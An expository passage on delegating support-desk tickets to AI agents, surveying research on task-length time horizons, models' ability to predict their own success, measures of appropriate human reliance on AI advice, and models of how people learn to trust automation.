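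Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs and 228 tasks. If only task length and the AI's overall capability mattered, repeated attempts at the same task should have had identical outcomes in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Much of what looks like chance among tasks of the same length therefore reflects stable differences between the tasks. Running the agent again won't help with a task it always fails, and someone who could tell which tasks it reliably completes and which it reliably fails would predict its success far better than someone who knows only that the job takes two hours.

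Nguyen and Fithian also found that task length predicts AI success better in some ranges than in others. They replaced the straight line in METR's model with a flexible curve, which was almost flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task in METR's set was scarcely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, longer tasks were clearly harder. Support tickets mostly take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, so a lead who sorted them by length might learn very little about which ones an AI would get right, though nobody has shown that the flat stretch exists outside METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also cite earlier work in which the time a person needs was a weak predictor of AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

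Time horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to work such as driving a car and operating a computer. The horizons grew at similar exponential rates but differed in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

Figures from inside AI companies show that success rates in daily work can be far below a benchmark curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives 80% to 89% for the shorter tasks and 67% to 80% for the longer ones. The comparison is loose, because the models and the methods of judging length differ. But OpenAI's agents in October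 were hardly less capable than a model METR had tested in the spring, so the nature of the work probably explains much of the difference.

Naam claims that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Some of the gap between his figures and METR's comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. But he puts the full gap at 33 times for OpenAI, so even a tenfold correction would leave more than a threefold difference.

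The kind of work affects the success rate at least as much as its length does. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates from the same report of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may reflect length, since launching a run could take longer than monitoring one. Even so, a researcher who applied one average to all six kinds of work would often delegate the wrong tasks.

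The rates also changed quickly. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and had doubled by October, so an estimate made in spring would have been far too low by autumn.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A time horizon measured on programming tasks would not have indicated either result.

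### Asking the model

A lead could also ask the agent how likely it is to resolve a ticket, but she has to ask before it starts if she wants to use the answer to decide whether to delegate.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families, Llama, GPT and Claude, to predict their success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate seemed to shrink from one Claude model to the next, while the other two families showed no trend.

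Most of the models could nevertheless rank the tasks better than chance. More often than not, they gave a higher probability to a task they went on to solve than to one they failed. Such a model is like the second lead, whose estimates were all too low but in the right order. A desk can correct a consistent overestimate by grading a sample of tickets. If the agent succeeds on 70% of the tickets to which it gives a 90% chance, the lead can read its 90% as 70%, but she can't do much with forecasts that are in the wrong order.

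The experiment left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. These models could have used that text to solve a short task before forecasting whether they would succeed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current agent would judge its chances.

Asking a model about a whole kind of task works less well. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable. Within a subject, their probabilities for individual cases were often consistently too high or too low. But the models were more accurate on cases where they gave more extreme probabilities, so in many tasks the probabilities still helped show which cases to leave to someone else.

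*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether models could predict several features of their own answers, including whether a question would be hard for them and whether they would refuse it. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better. Ezra and colleagues suspect that the limitation is fundamental, because a model cannot run itself to see what it would do.

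There is evidence that a language model's internal activity contains more information about its chances of success than the estimates it gives when asked. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes linear probes, simple statistical models that predicted success on mathematics and programming problems from internal activity recorded before the language model had produced any of its answer. If the information is already there, part of the difficulty may be getting the model to state it. A desk that rents its agent from a vendor usually can't inspect that activity, so for now the method is more useful to developers.

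A record of a model's past behaviour may predict what it will do better than the model's own opinion. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could predict how often they would behave in a given way on a set of evaluations, a broader question than whether they would succeed. The correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation, was 0.04 for models that saw only an abstract description of the evaluation. It was 0.19 with their own measured history and 0.24 with the exact questions.

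The experiment then gave the same histories to an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models themselves. Models were also no better at predicting their own behaviour from their own history than from another model's. The histories contained useful information, but models had no advantage in interpreting their own. A lead with a log of graded replies has the same kind of information and can sort it by type of ticket before using it.

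## How a mismatch lowers team performance, and how the loss is measured

A log of graded replies helps the lead decide which tickets to delegate. It helps less when the agent drafts replies for her staff to send or discard, because someone then has to judge every draft. A person working with a good adviser can do worse than either of them would alone.

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, give a simple example. They have the expert systems of the 1980s in mind, but nothing depends on the technology. An aid gives correct advice 70% of the time, and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. With the aid, the person reads its advice, thinks it over and accepts half of it, whether or not it is right. After rejecting advice, they have to solve the problem in the time that remains, and they are right only 40% of the time.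 Writing P(*x* | *y*) for the probability of *x* given *y*,

P(correct) = P(accept) × P(advice correct | accept) + P(reject) × P(person correct | reject)

= 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

This is the straight line from the delegation problem, except that it starts at 40% instead of 60%. The person has to accept two thirds of the advice to get back to the 60% they managed without it. They do best by accepting all of it, which gives 70%.

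The drop to 40% is an assumption. Without it, the person would score 65%, which is better than working alone but still worse than the aid. Lehner and colleagues also answer several objections, including that nobody would reject half the advice of an aid more accurate than they are. They think people are more likely to reject that much advice than to hand a decision to an algorithm they know is fallible.

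Another objection is that rejected advice may still help the person find the answer. One reply is that the aid could supply the helpful analysis without recommending anything. This reply is less convincing at a support desk, where a bad draft may contain the right refund rule and staff can edit it faster than they can write a new one.

The most important assumption is that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. Lehner and colleagues defend it as the default, because otherwise the weaker problem solver would outperform the stronger one before even attempting the problem. But people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to avoid making one. For example, someone who could not have written a reply may still notice that it quotes the wrong invoice.

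### What a little discrimination is worth

Suppose the person now accepts 70% of the correct advice and only 30% of the wrong advice. They accept correct advice on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of problems. They reject correct advice on 21% and wrong advice on another 21%, and solve 40% of those problems themselves:

P(correct) = 0.49 + (0.21 + 0.21) × 0.4 = 0.66

Some of the improvement comes from accepting 58% of the advice instead of 50%. Someone who accepted a random 58% would score 0.57, so most of the gain comes from telling good advice from bad.

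The person now does better than they would alone, but still worse than the aid. To beat the aid's 70%, they would have to accept about 78% of its correct advice and reject about 78% of its wrong advice. Even a poor aid is useful, though, to someone who is good enough at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A person who accepts 90% of correct advice and 10% of wrong advice scores 68% with an aid that is right only 55% of the time, which is better than either would do alone.

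People can also choose which problems to give the aid by judging their own chances of solving them. Lehner and colleagues imagine a person who keeps 70% of the problems they would solve and gives the aid 70% of those they would get wrong, accepting whatever it answers. The resulting success rate is 0.74, higher than the aid's alone. This method does better than reviewing the aid's advice only because it saves time. If reviewing did not lower the person's own success rate from 60% to 40%, a reviewer who accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice would also score 0.74.

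All these figures assume that the person is at least as likely to be right when the aid is wrong as when it is right. But an aid built to imitate human experts may fail on the same problems they do. In the extreme case, the person can solve only problems that the aid also solves, so rejecting its wrong advice never leads to a right answer. Lehner and colleagues call the harm from this overlap small, but their calculation also raises the person's success rate after a rejection back to 60%. If that rate stays at 40%, the result falls from 0.66 to 0.61.

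### Scoring each decision by how it turned out

To detect such losses in an experiment, researchers need to define good reliance. They usually say that people rely appropriately on an AI when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field's measures, describes over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

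Many measures in use are cruder than that. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Neither considers whether the AI was right, which is why Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues argue in *Assessing appropriate reliance* that most existing metrics measure agreement instead of appropriate reliance.

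Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of ratios that do take account of it. Participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. The researchers leave out every case in which the advice matched the first answer, because nobody can tell whose judgement the participant was relying on. They then calculate

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice correct

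relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was correct and the advice wrong

Suppose an employee grants or refuses 100 refund requests, and then sees the agent's decisions. On 30 requests she was wrong and the agent was right, and on 10 she was right and the agent was wrong. She switches to the agent's decision on 18 of the 30 and keeps her own on 7 of the 10, so her ratios are 0.6 and 0.7. By switching, she has corrected 18 mistakes and made 3 new ones.

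Each ratio means little without the other. Someone who followed the agent in a random 40% of disagreements would score about 0.4 and 0.6, and someone who always followed it would score 1 and 0. The two ratios always add up to about 1 when someone accepts the agent's decisions indiscriminately. Her ratios add up to 1.3, which shows that she can tell some of the agent's good decisions from its bad ones.

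Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right 86% of the time overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, and didn't tell participants how accurate it was. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced those verdicts.

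| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants without explanations switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that these participants were good at resisting wrong advice but severely under-relied on correct advice. A simpler reading is that they could hardly tell correct advice from wrong advice. Highlighting seems to have helped a little, with participants switching 39% of the time when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong, but the rise in relative AI reliance, from 30% to 39%, was only just statistically significant.

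Calling the group without explanations under-reliant is also odd. These participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own, while the advice was right 50% of the time. They would have done better to ignore the advice completely, so by the standard of best expected results they accepted too much of it. However, they had little chance to learn how accurate the AI was, because they had seen it on only two practice reviews.

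### Separating two kinds of loss

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by outcomes. If an AI's draft has a 90% chance of being right, an employee should send it. If the draft turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts her decision as over-reliance, although she would be right to do the same again.

Guo and colleagues also point out a contradiction. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have relied on it more. Yet when researchers count errors by outcome, most are cases where people accepted wrong advice, which suggests they should have relied on it less. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition doesn't distinguish relying on the AI too often from relying on it in the wrong cases. It also counts all mistakes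 equally, even though choosing a slightly less reliable answer matters less than choosing a much less reliable one.

Their framework considers a person who has her own answer, sees the AI's, and must choose between them. For example, when a staff member and the agent disagree on a refund request, exactly one of them is right. In 60% of these disagreements, a written rule covers the request, and the agent is right with probability 0.8. In the other 40%, the decision depends on the customer's history, and the agent is right with probability 0.3.

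Her reliance level is the share of these disagreements in which she follows the agent. Guo and colleagues leave cases of agreement out of this measure because either choice would give the same result.

The benchmark is the expected success of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely each side is to be right on each request and always follows the likelier one. She would follow the agent on the rule-based requests and herself on the others:

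benchmark = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

Guo and colleagues call her reliance level, 60%, the appropriate one. A higher level is over-reliance and a lower one is under-reliance.

The baseline is the result of the better of two policies, always following the agent or always following the member of staff. The first gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 and the second gives 0.40, so the baseline is 0.60. The benchmark is 0.16 higher, which is the most that choosing case by case could add.

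Now suppose the member of staff follows the agent in 80% of disagreements, chosen at random. Her expected success is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56. To see how much of the shortfall comes from relying too often, Guo and colleagues calculate the best anyone could do at the same reliance level. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the agent 80% of the time would do so on all the rule-based requests and on half of the others, which gives 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.68. The two losses, as shares of the available gain, are then

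reliance loss = (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.16 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (0.68 − 0.56) / 0.16 = 0.75

They add up to 1.25. A total above 1 means that she did worse than the better blanket policy.

| How she decides | Expected success | Best possible at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows whichever side is likelier to be right | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
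| Follows the agent in a random 60% of cases | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Follows the agent in a random 80% of cases | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always follows the agent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

If her manager noticed her over-relying and persuaded her to follow the agent in only 60% of disagreements, her reliance loss would disappear, but her success would fall from 0.56 to 0.52. Following the agent 60% of the time is best only for someone who can pick the right 60%. If she can't tell the requests apart, she should follow the agent every time. Guo and colleagues would count that as over-reliance, but it wouldn't be over-reliance by the standard used in earlier sections, which is the best result possible with the information available.

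The last row has a discrimination loss of 0 even though she doesn't distinguish between cases, because a reliance level of 100% leaves no choice about when to follow the AI. A low discrimination loss is therefore weak evidence of good judgement when people follow the AI almost every time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

### Reanalysing three experiments

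To calculate a benchmark from real data, a researcher has to estimate how likely the human and the AI each were to be right on each task. This is difficult when every task is a different piece of text, so Guo and colleagues calculate two versions. The higher one treats the recorded results as the whole truth. The ideal decision-maker can then, in effect, know which answer was right, which brings back some of the hindsight Guo and colleagues had objected to. The lower one groups similar tasks. Their conclusions hold with both versions.

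One reanalysis of Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews used the five conditions in which participants saw the AI's verdict. The AI was so much better than the participants that always accepting its verdict beat every group, and even an ideal decision-maker would barely have improved on that strategy. The experiment therefore gave people almost no chance to show that they could complement the AI.

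Participants who learned the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people distinguish the reviews on which the AI was better. But the figure is an average that is the same for every review, so it is hard to see how it could do that. The available gain was also so small that dividing by it can make modest differences look large.

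Bansal and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2021 by choosing an AI about as accurate as their participants. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI's answers came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. In all four conditions, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, but explanations did not improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI.

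Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but Guo and colleagues found that this lowered their performance very little. Someone who followed it equally often, but on the right questions, would have done almost as well as the ideal decision-maker. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller source of loss. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail.

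In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. According to Guo and colleagues, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have moved them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them decide when to rely on the AI.

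The framework cannot show why people choose the wrong cases. They may misjudge the AI's chances of being right, or their own. It also assumes the person picks one of two answers, so it fits a grant-or-refuse decision better than a draft that staff can edit.

### Higher accuracy from accepting more

An explanation or other intervention can make people more accurate without improving their judgement. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, show that if someone cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, their expected accuracy again changes linearly with the share of answers they accept, from 1 − *a* if they reject everything to *a* if they accept everything. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accepting half its answers gives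 an accuracy of 50%, and accepting 90% gives 66%. An explanation that only made the AI more persuasive could therefore raise accuracy by 16 percentage points, by raising acceptance from 50% to 90%.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical explanations of an AI's answers, each of which raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people accept only 30% of the AI's answers, all of them correct. With the second, they accept 90%, and all the answers they reject are correct. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanations would look equally good, even though the first makes people excellent at choosing which answers to accept and the second makes them worse than chance at choosing which to reject.

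Real explanations have had similar effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations increased the share of appropriate choices by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). When an AI is right three times as often as it is wrong, anything that makes people accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong, will increase the share of appropriate choices.

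*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured reliance using Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. With explanations that included examples, people were more willing to take correct advice (higher relative AI reliance) than with explanations based on features, but less able to resist wrong advice (lower relative self-reliance) than with no explanation. Whether examples help a team depends on how often people receive each kind of advice.

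Schoeffer and colleagues also reanalysed published experiments. In one by Liu and colleagues, the AI was right 67.4% of the time. Participants with static explanations accepted 85.9% of its answers and were right 61.5% of the time. They correctly overrode the AI on 4.1% of all decisions and wrongly overrode it on 10.0%. With interactive explanations, participants accepted 87.9% of the answers and were right 60.7% of the time. Accepting answers at random at those rates would have given accuracies of about 62% and 63%, so participants were no better than chance at choosing which answers to accept.

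Schoeffer and colleagues say that these participants over-relied on the AI because the best acceptance rate was 67.4%, the same as the AI's accuracy. That rate is best only for people who can tell exactly which answers are right. If these participants had accepted a random 67.4% of answers, they would have scored about 56%. They chose so poorly which answers to override that they would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Telling them that they over-relied would encourage probability matching, which would lower their accuracy.

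In another experiment, which Schoeffer and colleagues ran themselves, the AI was right 57.1% of the time, and participants who saw no explanations accepted 59.6% of its answers. Explanations that highlighted gendered features reduced acceptance to 56.5%, closer to the supposed ideal of matching the AI's success rate, but the team's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.0%.

A person who overrides an AI too often will do worse than the AI alone, however well they choose which answers to override. Each override either corrects an error or creates one. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes only 10 errors in 100 answers, so a person who overrides more than 20 answers will do worse than the AI even if they catch all 10 errors, because they will create more than 10 new ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the limit is 60 overrides.

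Small samples can also make people look more discerning than they are. If an AI gets seven of ten answers right, someone who accepts seven of the ten at random has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. A lead who tests a reviewer on ten drafts could easily mistake luck for skill.

### Trusting a weak aid too much

Accepting more advice raises accuracy only if the AI is good enough. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions based on noisy evidence, to work out what happens when the AI isn't good enough. In the model, a person looks for a signal, such as fraud in a ticket, and reports it when the evidence passes a threshold. An aid looks for the same signal and either raises an alert or stays silent. The person should lower the threshold after an alert and raise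 it after silence.

The better the aid, the further apart the two thresholds should be. A useless aid should not move the threshold, while a perfect one should determine the person's decision regardless of what the person sees. Meyer and Kuchar treat the distance a person actually uses as a measure of their trust in the aid. With too little trust, the team performs like the person alone, and as trust grows far beyond the right amount, it performs like the aid alone.

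The table gives results for a person with a sensitivity of 1, on the scale where guessing scores 0. The second column shows the best score Meyer and Kuchar found for the pair. Subtracting the person's score from this best score gives the loss from ignoring the aid, and subtracting the aid's score gives the loss from copying it.

| Aid's sensitivity | Best combined sensitivity | Loss from ignoring the aid | Loss from copying it |
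|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

Using the weak aid perfectly can raise the person's sensitivity by at most 0.08, but trusting it completely can cut their sensitivity in half. With the strong aid, the risk is trusting it too little. The pair can gain the most when the person and the aid are about equally good, and in that case too much trust and too little lower performance equally.

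These figures assume that the aid's evidence is independent of the person's. If both use the same evidence, the possible gains are smaller. The model also leaves out the effort an aid may save and any help it gives people in keeping track of a situation. Either benefit could justify using a weak aid.

Wiczorek and Meyer's students show how the loss can arise in practice. Their sensitivity was about 1.8 alone but only 1.6 with a poor aid, whose own sensitivity was 1.05. Meyer and Kuchar give a formula that approximates the best combined sensitivity:

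√(person² + aid² − 0.3 × person × aid)

Here it is about 1.9, assuming the two had independent evidence. The students therefore lost more by trusting the aid too much than they could have gained by using it perfectly.

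## What people believe about the AI's chances and their own

Wiczorek and Meyer's students would have done better to ignore the poor aid, but to see that, they had to know how good the aid was and how good they were without it. Nobody at a support desk knows *a* and *h* exactly either. People act on what they believe about both, so when costs are equal, the rule they can actually follow is

delegate when believed *a* > believed *h*

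Researchers have described the use of automation in roughly this way since Lee and Moray's work in the 1990s. As Biswas and colleagues summarise the idea, people are more likely to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. An error in either belief can therefore send tasks the wrong way:

believed gap = true gap + error about the AI − error about oneself

Suppose a member of staff resolves 60% of tickets and the agent resolves 70%, but she thinks the agent resolves 64% and that she resolves 66%. Each belief is off by only 6 points, but together they lead her to keep every ticket. She would still delegate correctly if she made only one of these errors, or if she overrated both the agent and herself by 15 points. So a survey that measures only her opinion of the agent can't show whether she will use it well.

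Biswas and colleagues measured both beliefs. Each participant did ten trials of each of the three tasks, 7,200 trials in all. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer before they saw its answer. This was delegation, although Biswas and colleagues describe it as accepting the AI's output, which sounds like adoption. Participants then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next one right and how confident they were in themselves.

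The odds of delegating rose by about 21% for each 10-point increase in belief in the AI and fell by about 14% for each 10-point increase in self-confidence, with the other rating held constant. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI matter more. However, the underlying coefficients are 1.92 and −1.54, with standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34, so the results are about as consistent with people weighing the two beliefs equally.

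People also changed how often they delegated much more gradually, as their beliefs about the AI changed, than the rule implies. By the same estimate, someone who delegates half the time when they think the AI is right 30% of the time would delegate about 76% of the time when they think it is right 90% of the time. The change may look gradual partly because the estimate averages over people who switch to delegating at different levels of belief.

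Participants' beliefs about the AI came partly from outside the current task. Before seeing any answers, they estimated its accuracy about 8 percentage points higher for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic. Between 30% and 40% of any difference in belief carried over to the next task. For example, a participant who finished the image questions thinking the AI was 85% accurate would start the grammar questions, where it was usually wrong, with an estimate 12 to 16 percentage points higher than a participant who finished thinking it was 45% accurate.

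### Half of a Bayesian step

Participants could have corrected a bad starting estimate as the answers came in. They adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half the amount required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence.

To see what half means here, treat the lead's belief about the agent as an imaginary record of *s* successes and *u* failures. Statisticians call this a beta prior. Her estimate of the agent's success rate is

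estimate = *s* / (*s* + *u*)

and each new reply adds 1 to *s* if it is correct or to *u* if it is wrong. Suppose she starts with 6 successes and 4 failures, an estimate of 60%. A correct reply takes her to 7/11, or 63.6%, and a wrong one takes her to 6/11, or 54.5%. A lead whose imaginary record had 60 successes and 40 failures would also start at 60%, but one correct reply would take her only to 60.4%.

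The right step therefore depends on how much weight a person gives to their starting belief. To find this out, Biswas and colleagues asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct and if it were wrong. For a Bayesian, these two beliefs differ by 1 / (*s* + *u* + 1). The lead's would differ by 9.1 points, or 1/11, so her imaginary record contains 10 cases.

On average, participants changed their estimates 0.52 times as much as this calculation required. If the lead updated half as much as a Bayesian, one correct reply would raise her estimate of the AI's success rate from 60% to 61.8% instead of 63.6%. After ten replies, nine of them correct, her estimate would be 67.5%, while a Bayesian's would be 15/20, or 75%. If her staff resolve 70% of tickets, the Bayesian would now delegate to the AI, but she would still leave every ticket with her staff.

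The benchmark depends on people's guesses about their own reactions. For the first answer in each task, people who updated at half the Bayesian rate moved half as far as they had predicted, and they may have exaggerated how much a hypothetical answer would sway them. Some participants' guesses also made no sense, such as a lower estimate after a success. The strictest check left 3,430 updates to analyse from 7,200 trials, but looser checks gave nearly the same result, between 0.47 and 0.49 of the Bayesian rate. Older research on judgement also often found that people revised their beliefs too slowly.

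### Learning from the latest outcome

A Bayesian who assumes that the agent's success rate never changes gives every reply the same weight, however old it is, so each new one moves her estimate less than the last. Psychologists have another model of learning, the delta rule, in which the steps don't shrink:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a learning rate of 0.1, a lead who thinks the agent succeeds 60% of the time would raise her estimate to 64% after a correct reply or lower it to 54% after a wrong one, whether it was the first reply or the thousandth. Older replies gradually lose their influence.

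*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compares seven models of learning, using data from three earlier experiments with 240 students. The students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, they learned whether the adviser had been right and moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was to be right next time. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55% and back.

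The Bayesian model with a fixed success rate described these students badly, because the latest outcome affected them far more than the model allows. The delta rule did better, but a learning rate high enough to reproduce the swing after each outcome made the longer-term estimates too unstable, and a lower rate made the swings too small.

The most successful model runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart to suggest that something has changed. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the switch came at a difference of 30 points. With those values, a lead who starts at 75% and sees two wrong replies and then a correct one would respond like this:

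| Latest reply | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate she reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong | 73% | 49% | 73% |
| Wrong | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| Correct | 71% | 56% | 71% |

She hardly reacts to the first failure. After the second, she believes the agent is worse than her staff, but a single success restores her opinion of it. If she used the estimate in the last column to assign each ticket, she would take the work away from the agent and give it back one ticket later.

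This model fitted best in seven of the eight conditions, and one unusual participant accounted for the exception. The best model varied more between individuals than between conditions. Among the 83% of students whose answers were clearly fitted best by one model, that model was the single or double delta rule for between 26% and 61%, depending on the condition. For 9% to 37%, it was a model in which people keep their estimate until the evidence convinces them it is wrong, and then jump to a new one. Others seemed not to learn at all, perhaps because they weren't trying to.

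Some psychologists think people normally learn probabilities in jumps. Defenders of the delta rule reply that the experiments showing jumps made it easiest to leave the slider where it was, so people didn't bother with small changes. In the ship experiments, the slider returned to 50% every time, which removed the temptation to leave the last answer in place but may have pulled answers towards the middle.

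One person could show both the slow updating in Biswas and colleagues' experiment and the strong effect of the latest outcome in Strickland and colleagues' data. A lead with a fixed learning rate of 0.03 closes 3% of the distance between her estimate and the outcome after every reply. A Bayesian who starts with an imaginary record of ten cases closes 9% after the first reply, but her steps shrink and fall below 3% by the 24th. From then on, the lead reacts more to each outcome than the Bayesian does. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the latest replies are better evidence than the old ones if the vendor may have replaced the model last week.

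A different kind of model drops the running estimate and relies on memory. In the one described by Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, a person stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome, and judges the automation by recalling similar experiences. Each memory has a strength,

strength = log(*t*₁^−*d* + *t*₂^−*d* + …) + noise

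where each *t* is the time since one occasion on which the person had that experience, and *d* sets how fast memories fade. Recent and frequent experiences therefore count most.

Lebiere and colleagues developed the model on a task in which people searched aerial images for a target. An automated assistant gave an immediate hint that was right 70% of the time, and a human commander gave one that was always right but arrived five seconds later. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability resembled people's ratings. On a single kind of task, averaging over many memories that fade in this way predicts much the same results as the delta rule. The memory model's advantage is that it accounts for similarity between tasks, so a lead could recall the agent's good password resets when she looks at another reset and its bad refunds when she looks at another refund.

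In both the ship experiments and Biswas and colleagues' study, participants learned whether the AI had been right even when they hadn't relied on it. But a lead who stops delegating tickets to the AI gets no more replies to judge. Failures will tend to correct an estimate of the AI's chances that is too high, but one that is too low may stay too low for as long as she keeps the tickets.

### From one question to another

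Even a lead who judges similarity carefully may be wrong about which tickets are similar for the agent. She can assume that a new colleague who can explain how tax works on an international invoice also knows how to read an ordinary one, but the same assumption is less safe with a language model.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people using one of a language model's answers to judge how it would do on another question. Respondents estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, covering school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles.

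For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used it to choose more of the questions as the survey went on. BERT predicted the changes better than larger and newer models did, so people's inferences were evidently regular enough for a program to learn.

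Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to work out which questions people would give each model after a short interaction. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them when mistakes mattered little, but worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident about the largest models. GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would give it than a less capable model did on the questions people would give that model.

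An example from the same work shows how this can happen. One model gets every arithmetic question right and everything else wrong. A second also solves multivariable calculus problems but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who tries the first model may correctly give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. A user who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will be right two thirds of the time.

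Vafa and colleagues prove that the same reversal is possible for any two models if one can correctly answer everything the other can and neither is always right or always wrong. The better model will have the lower success rate on the questions it receives for some pattern of user choices.

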